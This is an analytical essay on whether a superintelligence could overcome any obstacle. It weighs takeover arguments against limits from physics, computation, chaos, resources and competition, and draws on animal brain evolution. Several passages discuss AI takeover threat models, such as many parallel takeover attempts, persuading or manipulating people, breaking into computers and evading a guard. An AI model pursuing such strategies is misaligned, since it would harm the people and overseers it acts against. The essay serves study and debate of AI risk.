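# Whether a Superintelligence Can Overcome Any Obstacle

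## What it means to say that a superintelligence will find a way

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at almost every intellectual task. A common assumption in arguments about the danger of building one is that, if its goals clashed with human interests, it would get past any obstacle, such as a locked computer network, a shortage of money or an army. This assumption needs examining because intelligence is only one of the things that determine what a creature can do. A wolf goes hungry partly because it isn't intelligent enough to farm, but also because prey is scarce and other packs hunt the same herd. An AI would face scarcity and rivals too, and the question is how many of these obstacles better thinking could remove.

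AISafety.info, an educational site run by specialists and volunteers, makes the claim in nearly its purest form. Its article *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* responds to forecasters who think that killing every last person would be too hard even for a hostile AI. It describes a superintelligence as a powerful optimizer that pushes the world towards the state it prefers, "systematically overcoming any obstacles". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the control of advanced AI for two decades, makes a similar claim in *The Problem*, published in 2025. *The Problem* starts with the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans at once when an opponent blocks them. MIRI expects smarter-than-human AI to keep returning to its targets in the same way, "regardless of what wrench reality throws into their plans". It adds that such an AI could prepare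 many takeover attempts at once, and that "only one of them needs to work".

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, remark that people tend to assume without saying so that a superintelligence's power would be "practically unbounded". Wulfsohn (2018) describes this from experience in *The tyranny of the god scenario*. The picture of a machine that would arrive suddenly and hold "complete power over humanity" dominated Wulfsohn's thinking, even though Wulfsohn would have put the chance of that well below 50% if asked.

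Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have since taken the opposite view. In *From AGI to ASI*, they write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they support this with a table of limits from physics, computation and logic. They still think AI progress is unlikely to stall near the human level. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing.

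People who say that a superintelligence will find a way also accept that it would have limits. AISafety.info accepts that an AI's growth would end somewhere, if only because the solar system holds a finite amount of matter and energy. MIRI accepts that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times faster than ours might not develop technology 10,000 times faster, since tests take time. Hardly anyone in this dispute defends omnipotence when pressed. The disagreement is about where the limits lie and whether any of them would protect something people care about, and the phrase "it will find a way" is too vague to settle either question.

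### Intelligence, resources, competition and power

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* pairs this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues set a higher and more concrete standard. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it takes perhaps a tenth of the time.

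Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". This does not make it true by definition that a more intelligent agent will achieve its goals in a given environment. A general with an army achieves more than a prisoner with an equally good brain, but is not more intelligent. Legg and Hutter therefore score an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more, so that the advantages of one lucky position have little effect. The average also hides the tasks where the agent has no chance of success. As Genewein and colleagues point out, even the theoretical agent with the highest possible score does not get the highest reward in every environment.

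MIRI's definition comes closer to assuming the conclusion. It defines a superintelligence as an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". Such an AI would win a war against humanity more or less by definition, but the definition doesn't settle the hard question of whether better thinking brings greater military capacity, and how fast. To keep that question open, general intelligence has to mean the ability to solve new problems across many domains, not the means to carry out the solutions.

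Those means are resources. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list computation, data, money, communications, tools, infrastructure and help from people or other systems. They note that an outside service can carry out an operation that an AI model alone could only describe. What a model can do therefore depends greatly on what its operators connect it to. A resource constraint is a limit set by the energy, matter, time, data or equipment an agent can use.

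A competition constraint comes from other agents, who may want the same things as the superintelligence or may simply resist it. Unlike a shortage, these agents can change what they do when they see what the superintelligence is planning.

Lastly, power is what an agent's position allows it to achieve. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines it as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, so an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses a similar definition, the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures power by how well the best possible behaviour would do from a given position, averaged over many goals. Because both definitions assume that the agent chooses perfectly, they are useful for separating its position from how clever it is.

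### Three claims in one phrase

With these terms in hand, "a superintelligence will find a way" splits into three claims of very different strength.

The strong claim is that a superintelligence will get past any obstacle. One counterexample is enough to refute this, and counterexamples are easy to find. For example, a careful ten-year-old can hold any opponent, however intelligent, to a draw at tic-tac-toe. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the same point about larger games in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, where he argues that sometimes no path to victory exists. Anyone defending the strong claim has to specify which obstacles it covers, and that makes it a different claim.

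The search claim is that if some plan would work with the means at hand, a superintelligence will find it. Showing that an obstacle is insurmountable does not refute this, because no plan would overcome such an obstacle. A critic would have to produce a plan that the superintelligence missed and that would have worked with the means it had at the time. Such cases are hard to recognise, since someone else has to find the plan first.

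Taken literally, though, the search claim is also too strong. Suppose a safe has a four-digit code and locks for good after three wrong tries. A plan that opens it exists, since entering the right code would work. But if nothing in the surroundings gives a clue to the code, no amount of thought can improve the odds beyond 3 in 10,000. The claim has to be limited to plans that a superintelligence could identify from the available evidence, which might well include clues that people had overlooked, such as worn keys or the owner's birthday.

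The goal claim is that a superintelligence will reach most goals by some route, even if many routes are closed. A reader expressed this idea in a reply to the LessWrong posting of Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, which argues that some systems, such as the weather, are impossible to predict far ahead. The reader answered that people cope with weather by finding ways to handle whatever comes, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball out of the regions where its path becomes chaotic. On this view, intelligence is about steering, and an agent can often arrange not to depend on things it cannot predict.

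One closed route is no evidence against the goal claim. To refute it, a critic must show that all the routes to a large class of goals pass through the same bottleneck. If a goal has ten independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If every route instead depends on the same permit, and there is a 20% chance of getting it, the chance of success is at most 20%, however many routes the planner adds. MIRI's remark that only one attempt needs to work is therefore persuasive to the extent that the attempts are close to independent. Whether attempts to take over the world would be is a separate question.

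### The model of reachable outcomes

A simple model separates the three claims. An agent's reachable outcomes are all those it could bring about if it chose perfectly, given its resources, time and opponents. The agent's intelligence determines how close it comes to the best of these outcomes.

Let V* be the value, by the agent's own goals, of the best outcome in the reachable set, and let V be the value of the outcome the agent gets. V cannot exceed V*. More intelligence narrows the gap between them, but once V equals V*, more intelligence cannot get the agent a better outcome from that set. A brilliant agent can therefore do worse than a mediocre one with better options. If the brilliant agent's best reachable outcome is worth 60 and it achieves that outcome, while the mediocre agent gets 70% of a possible 100, the mediocre agent ends up ahead by 70 to 60.

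This model simplifies Tarsney's, which represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, with branches for the agent's choices and for chance events. A strategy fixes what the agent does at every choice, and each strategy yields a lottery, a probability distribution over final outcomes. The reachable set is the set of all lotteries that some strategy yields. For example, a person in front of the safe can reach a lottery with a 0.03% chance of opening the door. One situation gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other does. Tarsney proves that if the first situation also offers lotteries that the second doesn't, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first.

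That result matters because the reachable set can grow. An agent that spends its first month earning money or gathering information will have more options afterwards than if it had done nothing. Tarsney shows that free information never shrinks the set, since the agent can always ignore what it learns, and suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems) tend to widen it in every direction. Intelligence can therefore help an agent both make better use of the means it has and acquire more over time. Strictly speaking, a perfect chooser's initial reachable set already includes whatever it could do after acquiring those means. In practice, it is useful to ask separately what an agent could do with what it has today, and what more it could acquire and how soon.

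Tarsney acknowledges how idealised this is. Real choices nearly always close some options while opening others. For example, money spent on one plan can't be spent on the next. So one real situation rarely offers every option that another does, plus others.

The model also helps sort critics by what they attack. The table of limits from Genewein and colleagues concerns the edge of the reachable set. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a different objection, that fears of an all-powerful superintelligence "appear exaggerated" because extra computation helps greatly with well-structured problems like chess, coding and theorem proving but brings diminishing returns in open-ended, realistic settings. This objection bears on the search claim because it concerns how close any thinker can get to V*. It could be right or wrong whatever the size of the reachable set.

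### A courier with two hours

A courier has two hours to deliver a parcel to a town 300 km away by road, in a car with a top speed of 100 km/h. A poor driver who takes wrong turns and stops for coffee might cover 150 km of the route in that time, while a perfect driver would cover 200 km. The perfect driver gets 50 km further but is still 100 km short, so no driving plan can get the parcel there on time.

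Chartering a small aircraft would work if there is an airfield near each end, but it costs money and requires the owner's consent. If the courier has the money and the owner is willing, on-time delivery was in the reachable set from the beginning, and the courier only has to think of chartering. Intelligence helps most in cases like this, and the search claim fits them best. If the courier has no money, the obstacle is a resource constraint. If the owner refuses, or a rival has already booked the only aircraft, it is a competition constraint.

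A clever courier would look for other ways to get the aircraft. The client might advance the money, or the owner might give way to a good argument or a threat. With a week's notice, the courier could have saved up or found a second aircraft. Each of these moves would give the courier more options, but each depends on time or on how another person responds. A superintelligent courier would be far better at all of them, but would still have to make them in only two hours.

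Whether the goal claim holds also depends on the purpose of the errand. If the recipient only needs to read a document, the courier can send a scan in a minute instead of travelling 300 km, but a donor kidney has to be physically carried the whole way. The goal claim is more plausible when many different events would count as success than when the goal itself requires the hard part.

### What "smarter" does and does not imply

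The usual argument that an AI will get past an obstacle because it is smarter than its opponents needs the premise that getting past the obstacle is among the outcomes the AI can reach. A smarter agent gets nearer to the best of its reachable outcomes. For the courier in the car, getting past the obstacle isn't one of them, and it wouldn't be for a better courier either.

In ordinary argument, it is easy to miss the gap between an AI being more intelligent than people and people being unable to control or resist it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, reconstructs an argument that four speakers used: AI surpasses human intelligence; a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings; so humans cannot control, negotiate with or contest it. Even if an AI is better at modelling people, the conclusion also depends on what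 the AI has access to and what the people around it can still do.

AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* tries to supply the missing premise by comparing a superintelligence to the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. An ordinary player can be sure that Carlsen will win without being able to name the moves. The article rightly adds that this abstract argument only matters if there is a large and complex space of strategies to search, and it says that the real world is "plenty complex". But a large space of strategies may not contain one that works. There are thousands of possible driving routes between two towns, but if the shortest is 300 km, none of them gets a 100 km/h car there in under three hours. A working strategy is more likely to exist if the options do not all share the same weakness. The most useful part of the article is therefore its list of concrete methods, which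 include making money, persuading people, breaking into computers and developing new technology. Each is a claim about what an AI could do, and people can check it against evidence. The comparison with Carlsen cannot be checked in that way, because the rules of chess already guarantee both players a board, a full set of pieces and a turn to move.

The reverse mistake is at least as common. Someone tries to imagine how an AI could get past a safeguard, comes up with nothing, and concludes that the safeguard is sound. But one person's failed search is weak evidence about the reachable set, and weaker still when the opponent searches better than that person does. Sotala similarly argues that the existence of limits on prediction does not show that humans are anywhere near them. In 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that no method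 could solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Computer scientists had long worked on that assumption, and many capable people had failed to find a faster method even though one existed. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The case supports the search claim much more than the strong one, because a proof requires neither physical equipment nor anyone's consent.

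The courier's arithmetic is a better kind of evidence that no way exists. Two hours at 100 km/h is 200 km, which rules out every driving plan at once, including those nobody has thought of. A superintelligence could not find a flaw in this argument. But the argument applies only to plans that fit its description, so it does not rule out the aircraft. When someone offers a proof that an AI could not get past some barrier, we therefore need to check both whether the proof is valid and whether the AI could do something the proof does not describe.

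## Limits set by physics, computation and uncertainty

Genewein and colleagues sort the limits on any superintelligence into six groups: fundamental physics, real time, the handling of matter, ignorance, computational complexity and logic. Some of these limits are much better established than others. The limits from logic are theorems, so they hold for any mind or machine. Those from physics follow from laws that have survived many tests. In computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem takes, many of the best-known limits are conjectures, which people believe largely because nobody has found a way round them. Those failed searches are weak evidence that a superintelligence would also fail, since it would be more capable than the people who searched.

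### Energy, distance and matter

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated that a computer must give off at least E = kT ln 2 of heat for each bit of information it erases. Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A one-gigawatt data centre could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

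Current hardware uses far more energy than this limit requires. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 240 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, engineers could in theory make the chip more than 200,000 times as efficient before reaching the limit. A computer that never erased anything could use even less energy, though nobody has built a practical one.

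The Landauer limit rules out some plans. Suppose an AI tries to decrypt a file by testing every possible 256-bit key. If testing each of the roughly 10⁷⁷ keys erases a single bit, the search takes about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, which is more than the sun gives off in 10²² years. But the AI might steal the key or find a flaw in the cipher, and either would take far less energy.

The speed of light limits coordination because no message can travel faster than about 300,000 km per second. A message between opposite sides of the Earth, 20,000 km apart along the surface, takes at least 67 milliseconds, or about 100 in optical fibre, where light travels a third more slowly. A signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. For an AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person, a 0.2-second round trip through fibre would be like a 33-minute wait. Such an AI could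 not work as one tightly coordinated mind across the planet, so its parts would have to act on their own between messages. But human organisations have always had to do this, usually with longer delays, and the same speed limit would apply to any opponent's messages.

Two other physical limits are more remote. Bremermann's limit allows a kilogram of matter to process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a region of a given size and energy can hold.

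When no simulation is accurate enough to replace an experiment, an AI has to wait for the cells to divide or the economy to respond, which could slow its research considerably. Handling matter also takes time and energy, though the minimum energy required often costs far less than people pay now. A kilogram in low Earth orbit moves at about 7.8 km per second, so it has about 30 megajoules of kinetic energy, roughly a dollar's worth of electricity. In the early 2020s, launch customers paid well over a thousand times that. Better engineering could eliminate most of that price, although the 30 megajoules would still be needed.

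### What no program can decide

Some problems have no general method of solution. The best-known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

1. Suppose that someone has written a program H that takes any program and its input, and always gives the right answer.
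2. Use H to build another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it runs H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then does the opposite. If the answer is "stops", D runs for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H's answer is that D stops, D runs for ever. If H's answer is that D runs for ever, D stops.
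4. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

The proof doesn't depend on how clever the programmer is or how fast the computer is, so it applies to a superintelligence as well. But it only rules out a single program that handles every case. Many individual programs are easy to judge, and an engineer who needs a guarantee can write software in a form that is easy to check. The theorem is also an obstacle for people who want a general method of checking what an AI's code will do.

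Proof has limits too. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic, and a computer could list them, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from them. The Busy Beaver numbers provide examples. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a very simple computer with n internal states can take before it stops, excluding those that never stop. Mathematicians have established that BB(5) is 47,176,870. A decade ago the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the standard axioms of set theory cannot determine the value of BB(8000). According to Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, a series of AI-assisted improvements has since lowered this to BB(230). A superintelligence that reasoned from those axioms could never prove the value of BB(230), but it is hard to think of a goal that would require it to.

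### Conjectured barriers and hard problems

Many limits in computational complexity are less certain. One example involves the problem called 3-SAT, which can be described in terms of a guest list. A host is choosing among n possible guests, and each of the host's relatives has three wishes, such as "invite Ann" or "leave out Bob". A relative is satisfied if at least one of their wishes comes true, and the problem is to decide whether any list would satisfy every relative. Checking a proposed list is quick, but there are 2ⁿ lists to try, or about 10³⁰ for 100 guests.

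NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and P is the class it can quickly solve. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, a quick method for 3-SAT would give quick methods for every problem in NP. Most specialists believe no such method exists, and therefore that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

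In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that for some constant c greater than zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Other researchers used it to argue that many further problems were hard. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. In their complexity theory blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) give the running time of OpenAI's method as 2^(n × log log n / √(log n)), leaving out constants and smaller factors. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c.

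Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, list the failed attempts of many researchers among the reasons for believing several conjectures of this kind, but note that these attempts are "not mathematical evidence". Fortnow and Gasarch (2016), in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, acknowledged that nobody could be completely confident in a strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis or in the Unique Games Conjecture, but thought a disproof of either unlikely in the near future. Ten years later, AI systems refuted the strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

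The refutation may never help anyone solve a real problem, though. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's method just tries every combination until a problem reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) predict that no version of the method will ever beat the 3-SAT solvers that engineers already use.

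Worst-case hardness seldom determines whether a practical problem can be solved, because real problems are rarely the worst cases. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour through a set of places, and the best general methods take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n places. Yet in 2006 a team including David Applegate and William Cook found the shortest tour through 85,900 points in the layout of a microchip and proved it was the shortest. Their software exploited regularities that a worst-case problem may not have. Most users don't need the shortest tour, since one that is 1% longer will do.

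Cryptography is the main exception. A cipher's designer chooses problems that seem hard in nearly every instance, and an attacker whose answer is 1% off gets nothing. A barrier from complexity theory could stop an AI here, though the barrier is only conjectured. Fortnow and Gasarch ask what P = NP would let anyone do, besides break codes, that other methods cannot already do.

A system that searches better can also find out sooner which searches are hopeless. In October 2026 OpenAI showed that a computer can multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* that OpenAI then proved that any circuit that multiplies them using ordinary arithmetic needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. The proof doesn't cover circuits that work directly on individual bits, so a faster circuit of that kind might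 exist.

P versus NP remains open. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in early October, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) noted in *Open No More* that its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, and that none of the results brought P versus NP closer to a resolution. Fortnow still expects the question to need techniques that AI won't find on its own, but admits failing to foresee in 2022 that AI would be finding proofs within five years.

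### AIXI, the best agent on average

The usual model of how well an agent could do with unlimited computation is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI starts by considering every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. As it makes observations, it updates the probability of each environment, and at every step it takes the action with the highest expected reward over its planning horizon.

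This lets us state the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence more exactly. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect there. No agent scores higher than AIXI.

Still, AIXI can fail badly in a particular environment. Suppose it has to choose between two doors with no clue as to which is which. One leads to a lifetime of reward and the other to an empty room with no way out. If AIXI takes the right-hand door and the reward is behind the left, a crude program that always goes left will do better. More intelligence wouldn't help, because AIXI can only learn which door is correct by going through one, and it can't undo a mistake. In an environment that allowed a second try, it would soon catch up. A superintelligence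 has the same difficulty with any plan where it can't recover from the first failure.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it is uncomputable. To weigh every environment exactly, it would have to know which programs ever produce their next output, which would require solving the halting problem. Computable approximations improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

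Because AIXI is uncomputable, the environments it considers don't include itself or a second AIXI, and this omission matters for any question about rivals. In 2025 Meulemans and colleagues extended the theory to agents that are part of their world and can reason about others like themselves. Another criticism is that average performance across all computable worlds may be a poor guide to performance in ours.

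### Chaos and pinball

Gathering more data helps little in chaotic systems, where small errors in what we know about the present state grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson argue that this severely limits some abilities, however intelligent the agent is. In their example, detailed weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate record when predicting more than about ten days ahead.

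Another of their examples is pinball, and a rough calculation shows how quickly the errors grow. Suppose the ball strikes a round bumper nearly head-on, and our estimate of where it hits is slightly off. Because the surface curves, the ball leaves at a slightly different angle from the one we expected, and the error grows as it travels. If the bumper's radius is 5 cm (counting the ball's own radius) and the next bumper is 10 cm away, the error grows about fivefold with each bounce. An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, reaches 2.4 cm after twelve bounces, and by then we can barely tell whether the ball will hit the next bumper. Measuring the ball's initial position 100,000 times more precisely would let us predict only about seven more bounces.

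The same arithmetic applies to forecasts. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day. An initial error e becomes e × 2ᵗ after t days, so the forecast stays useful for log₂(L/e) days, where L is the largest error we can tolerate. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds log₂(1000) days, or about ten. Another ten days would require another thousandfold improvement. The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. If so, each improvement in precision adds less time than the one before, and there may be a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however precise the measurements.

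Some features of chaotic systems can still be predicted. We can be confident that January in Oslo will be colder than July, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find such patterns that people have missed. But in some chaotic systems, they write, even the statistics shift unpredictably, and they think it likely that chaos in the brain makes important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too. If so, manipulating people would be harder, although this is much less certain than the pinball calculation.

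### Steering without predicting

An agent can often control a system without being able to predict its behavior far ahead. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in twelve bounces, but watches it come down and moves the flipper at the right moment. Frequent correction can keep even exponentially growing errors small. Suppose a system's distance from its target doubles every day. An agent that brings it back to within 1 unit each morning will keep it within 2 units at all times. If the agent stops for ten days, the distance can reach 1,024 units.

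Sensitivity to small changes can be an advantage. In the 1980s NASA's ISEE-3 spacecraft had little fuel left, but its path under the gravity of the Earth and Moon was so sensitive that its controllers managed to send it past a comet with small, well-timed burns. They could do this because they knew where the spacecraft was and could keep correcting its course.

Steering therefore requires the agent to stay in contact with the system, act faster than the errors grow, and have enough force to make a difference. Nobody can push a hurricane back out to sea, however well they track it. An agent that cuts off contact after launching a secret plan can't correct mistakes, which is a serious weakness if the plan depends on a chaotic system.

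An agent that can neither predict nor steer an event can still prepare for it. A town that doesn't know which of its five coastal shelters a storm will hit near can stock all five, but it then pays for five sets of supplies instead of one. Preparation takes more resources when the agent knows less, so it helps a rich agent more than a poor one.

Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable. Suppose a guard rolls a die each night to decide which of four doors to watch. An intruder who picks one door has a 25% chance of meeting the guard, and a superintelligent intruder who knows only the procedure can't do any better. If the job takes ten nights, the chance of never meeting the guard is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Intelligence would help the intruder find a better approach, such as a way to see the die, bribe the guard or finish the job in one night.

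Manipulating people is similar, because a swindler doesn't need to know how any one person will respond. If each of 500 people has an independent 1% chance of falling for a message, the chance that at least one will is over 99%. Heninger and Johnson's argument about the brain is stronger when a plan requires lasting, precise control of one particular person, such as the only official who can authorise something.

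### How well AI forecasts

Existing forecasts give some idea of how close people already are to these limits. Heninger and Johnson point out that a task may leave little room above human ability either because it is so easy that people do it almost perfectly or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well.

AI has improved hurricane forecasting. Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry reports that, through 6 September of the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and did about as well on storm strength. AI weather models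 start from much the same observations as older ones, so much of this gain probably comes from making better use of information that forecasters already had. An extra day helps people who have to evacuate a city, but it is far less than would be needed to forecast individual storms months ahead.

Forecasts of political and economic events allow a more direct comparison with people. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026), AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in September 2026. No AI had won it before. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026). The gap was similarly small in spring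 2026 but had been 20 points a year earlier.

The tie has two possible explanations. The bots may have only just reached the professionals' level as they improve, in which case they should soon surpass it. Or both teams may be close to the best that anyone can do with the public information available when the questions are asked. The second explanation will become much more plausible if the bots keep improving at other tasks but remain tied with the professionals here for several more rounds. Even then, it would apply only to questions like these, not to an AI that had private information or could influence the events it was forecasting.

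### Cheap proofs of impossibility

The real limits are specific, and they do not amount to a general proof that machines will never be a threat. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), dated April Fools' Day, parodies attempts to stretch them into one. It offers seven proofs that no machine could be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because nobody has said whether it refers to height, weight or volume. Another is that a machine can never be larger than the same machine and a human together. The last combines quantum mechanics with Gödel's theorem, adds some equations, and omits the remaining details as too technical.

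The parody suggests testing an argument about intelligence by replacing intelligence with size and checking whether the result would also show that cranes are impossible. "Intelligence has physical limits, so a machine can't be much more intelligent than we are" fails, because size has physical limits too and cranes are much bigger than people. The argument that the exact weather can't be forecast six weeks ahead does much better. It specifies which quantity has to be known and how fast errors in it grow, so we can check how much precision the forecast would need.

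Claims about curing ageing are harder to judge, because the body is extremely complicated and researchers don't fully understand why it ages. This gap in understanding doesn't show that a cure is impossible. The parody's first proof makes the same mistake when it argues that no machine can outgrow a human because biologists can't fully explain how humans grow. To show that a superintelligence could not cure ageing, someone would have to identify something that every possible cure needs and show that the AI could not get it, which a list of physical and logical limits does not do by itself.

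## What holds animals back, and how humans got past it

Scarce food, predators and rivals usually stop animals long before the limits of physics or logic do. Biologists have measured how much a better brain helps with these problems, and what disadvantages it brings. Their results are the closest thing we have to a test of how much an animal gains from extra intelligence when its circumstances stay the same.

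### The price of a brain

An animal can only use the energy it gets from food, and brains use a lot of it. The adult human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy, according to *From fossils to mind*, so a gram of brain uses about ten times as much energy as an average gram of the body. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the brain's share of resting energy at 3–4% in most mammals, about 8% in monkeys and apes, 20–25% in adult humans, and roughly 87% in human newborns. If a monkey's brain doubled in size and nothing else changed, the monkey would need about 8% more food each day at rest.

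A starving animal can let its muscles shrink, but it can't reduce its brain's energy use, and an interruption in the energy supply generally does the brain lasting harm, as *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* explains. So the food supply in the worst month of the year may matter more than the average supply. A brain that helps an animal find 10% more food in summer is of little use if the animal can't feed it in February.

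The expensive brain hypothesis holds that brains often stay small, even where larger ones would be useful, because animals can't keep larger ones fed. *Does the expensive brain hypothesis apply to amphibians and reptiles?* lists some evidence that warm-blooded animals have smaller brains on small islands and where food runs short each season. *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (Song, Griesser and van Schaik, 2025) traces differences in brain size to body temperature and to how much parents invest in their young.

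Large brains also take a long time to grow, and breeding later slows a population's compound growth. Suppose every female in two populations leaves two surviving daughters, but daughters mature in one year in the first population and ten in the second. After 20 years, one founding female has 2²⁰ descendants, or about a million, in the latest generation of the first population, and four in that of the second. *Slowly but Surely* reports that larger-brained primate species start breeding later but that more of their young survive. Each female may leave as many surviving offspring over her lifetime as a female of a smaller-brained species, but the population still can't grow as fast.

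### The Darwinian demon and the rival next door

Energy that an animal puts into its brain can't also go into eggs, and the same is true of every other use of its food. *Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade‐offs* attributes trade-offs between traits to this limit. Without them, natural selection would improve every trait at once and produce what the biologist Richard Law called a Darwinian demon. *The role of telomeres in the mechanisms and evolution of life-history trade-offs* describes the demon as an organism with infinite fecundity and lifespan.

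Real parents have to compromise. *The stagnation paradox* gives the example of parents that have too many young and then struggle to survive and breed again. The trade-off can also appear within a single brood. Suppose each chick in a nest of n has a 1 − n/10 chance of surviving, because the parents have to divide the food. The parents then raise n(1 − n/10) chicks on average, which is 2.5 from a brood of five but only 1.6 from a brood of eight. A cleverer bird that found more food might improve each chick's chance to 1 − n/12. Its best brood would be six, of which three would survive on average. In the terms of this report, cleverness has slightly enlarged the bird's set of reachable outcomes, but adding a seventh chick would still reduce the average number that survive.

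Other species impose limits as well. Predators kill even well-fed animals, and competitors eat food that other animals need. The principle of competitive exclusion holds that two species that depend on the same scarce resource in the same way can't live together indefinitely in a stable environment, because even a slight advantage will eventually let one replace the other. In the early 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature with no brain, on a fixed ration of bacteria. Each did well alone, but when Gause put them together, one died out within weeks.

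In the simplest models of competition for food, the species that can maintain its numbers on the least food wins. Suppose one species can maintain its numbers when the food supply falls to 3 units and another needs 5. The first keeps multiplying until only 3 units are left, and the second dies out. A bigger brain increases the amount of food an animal needs, so it helps only if it brings in more food than it uses.

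### Breeding cleverer fish and flies

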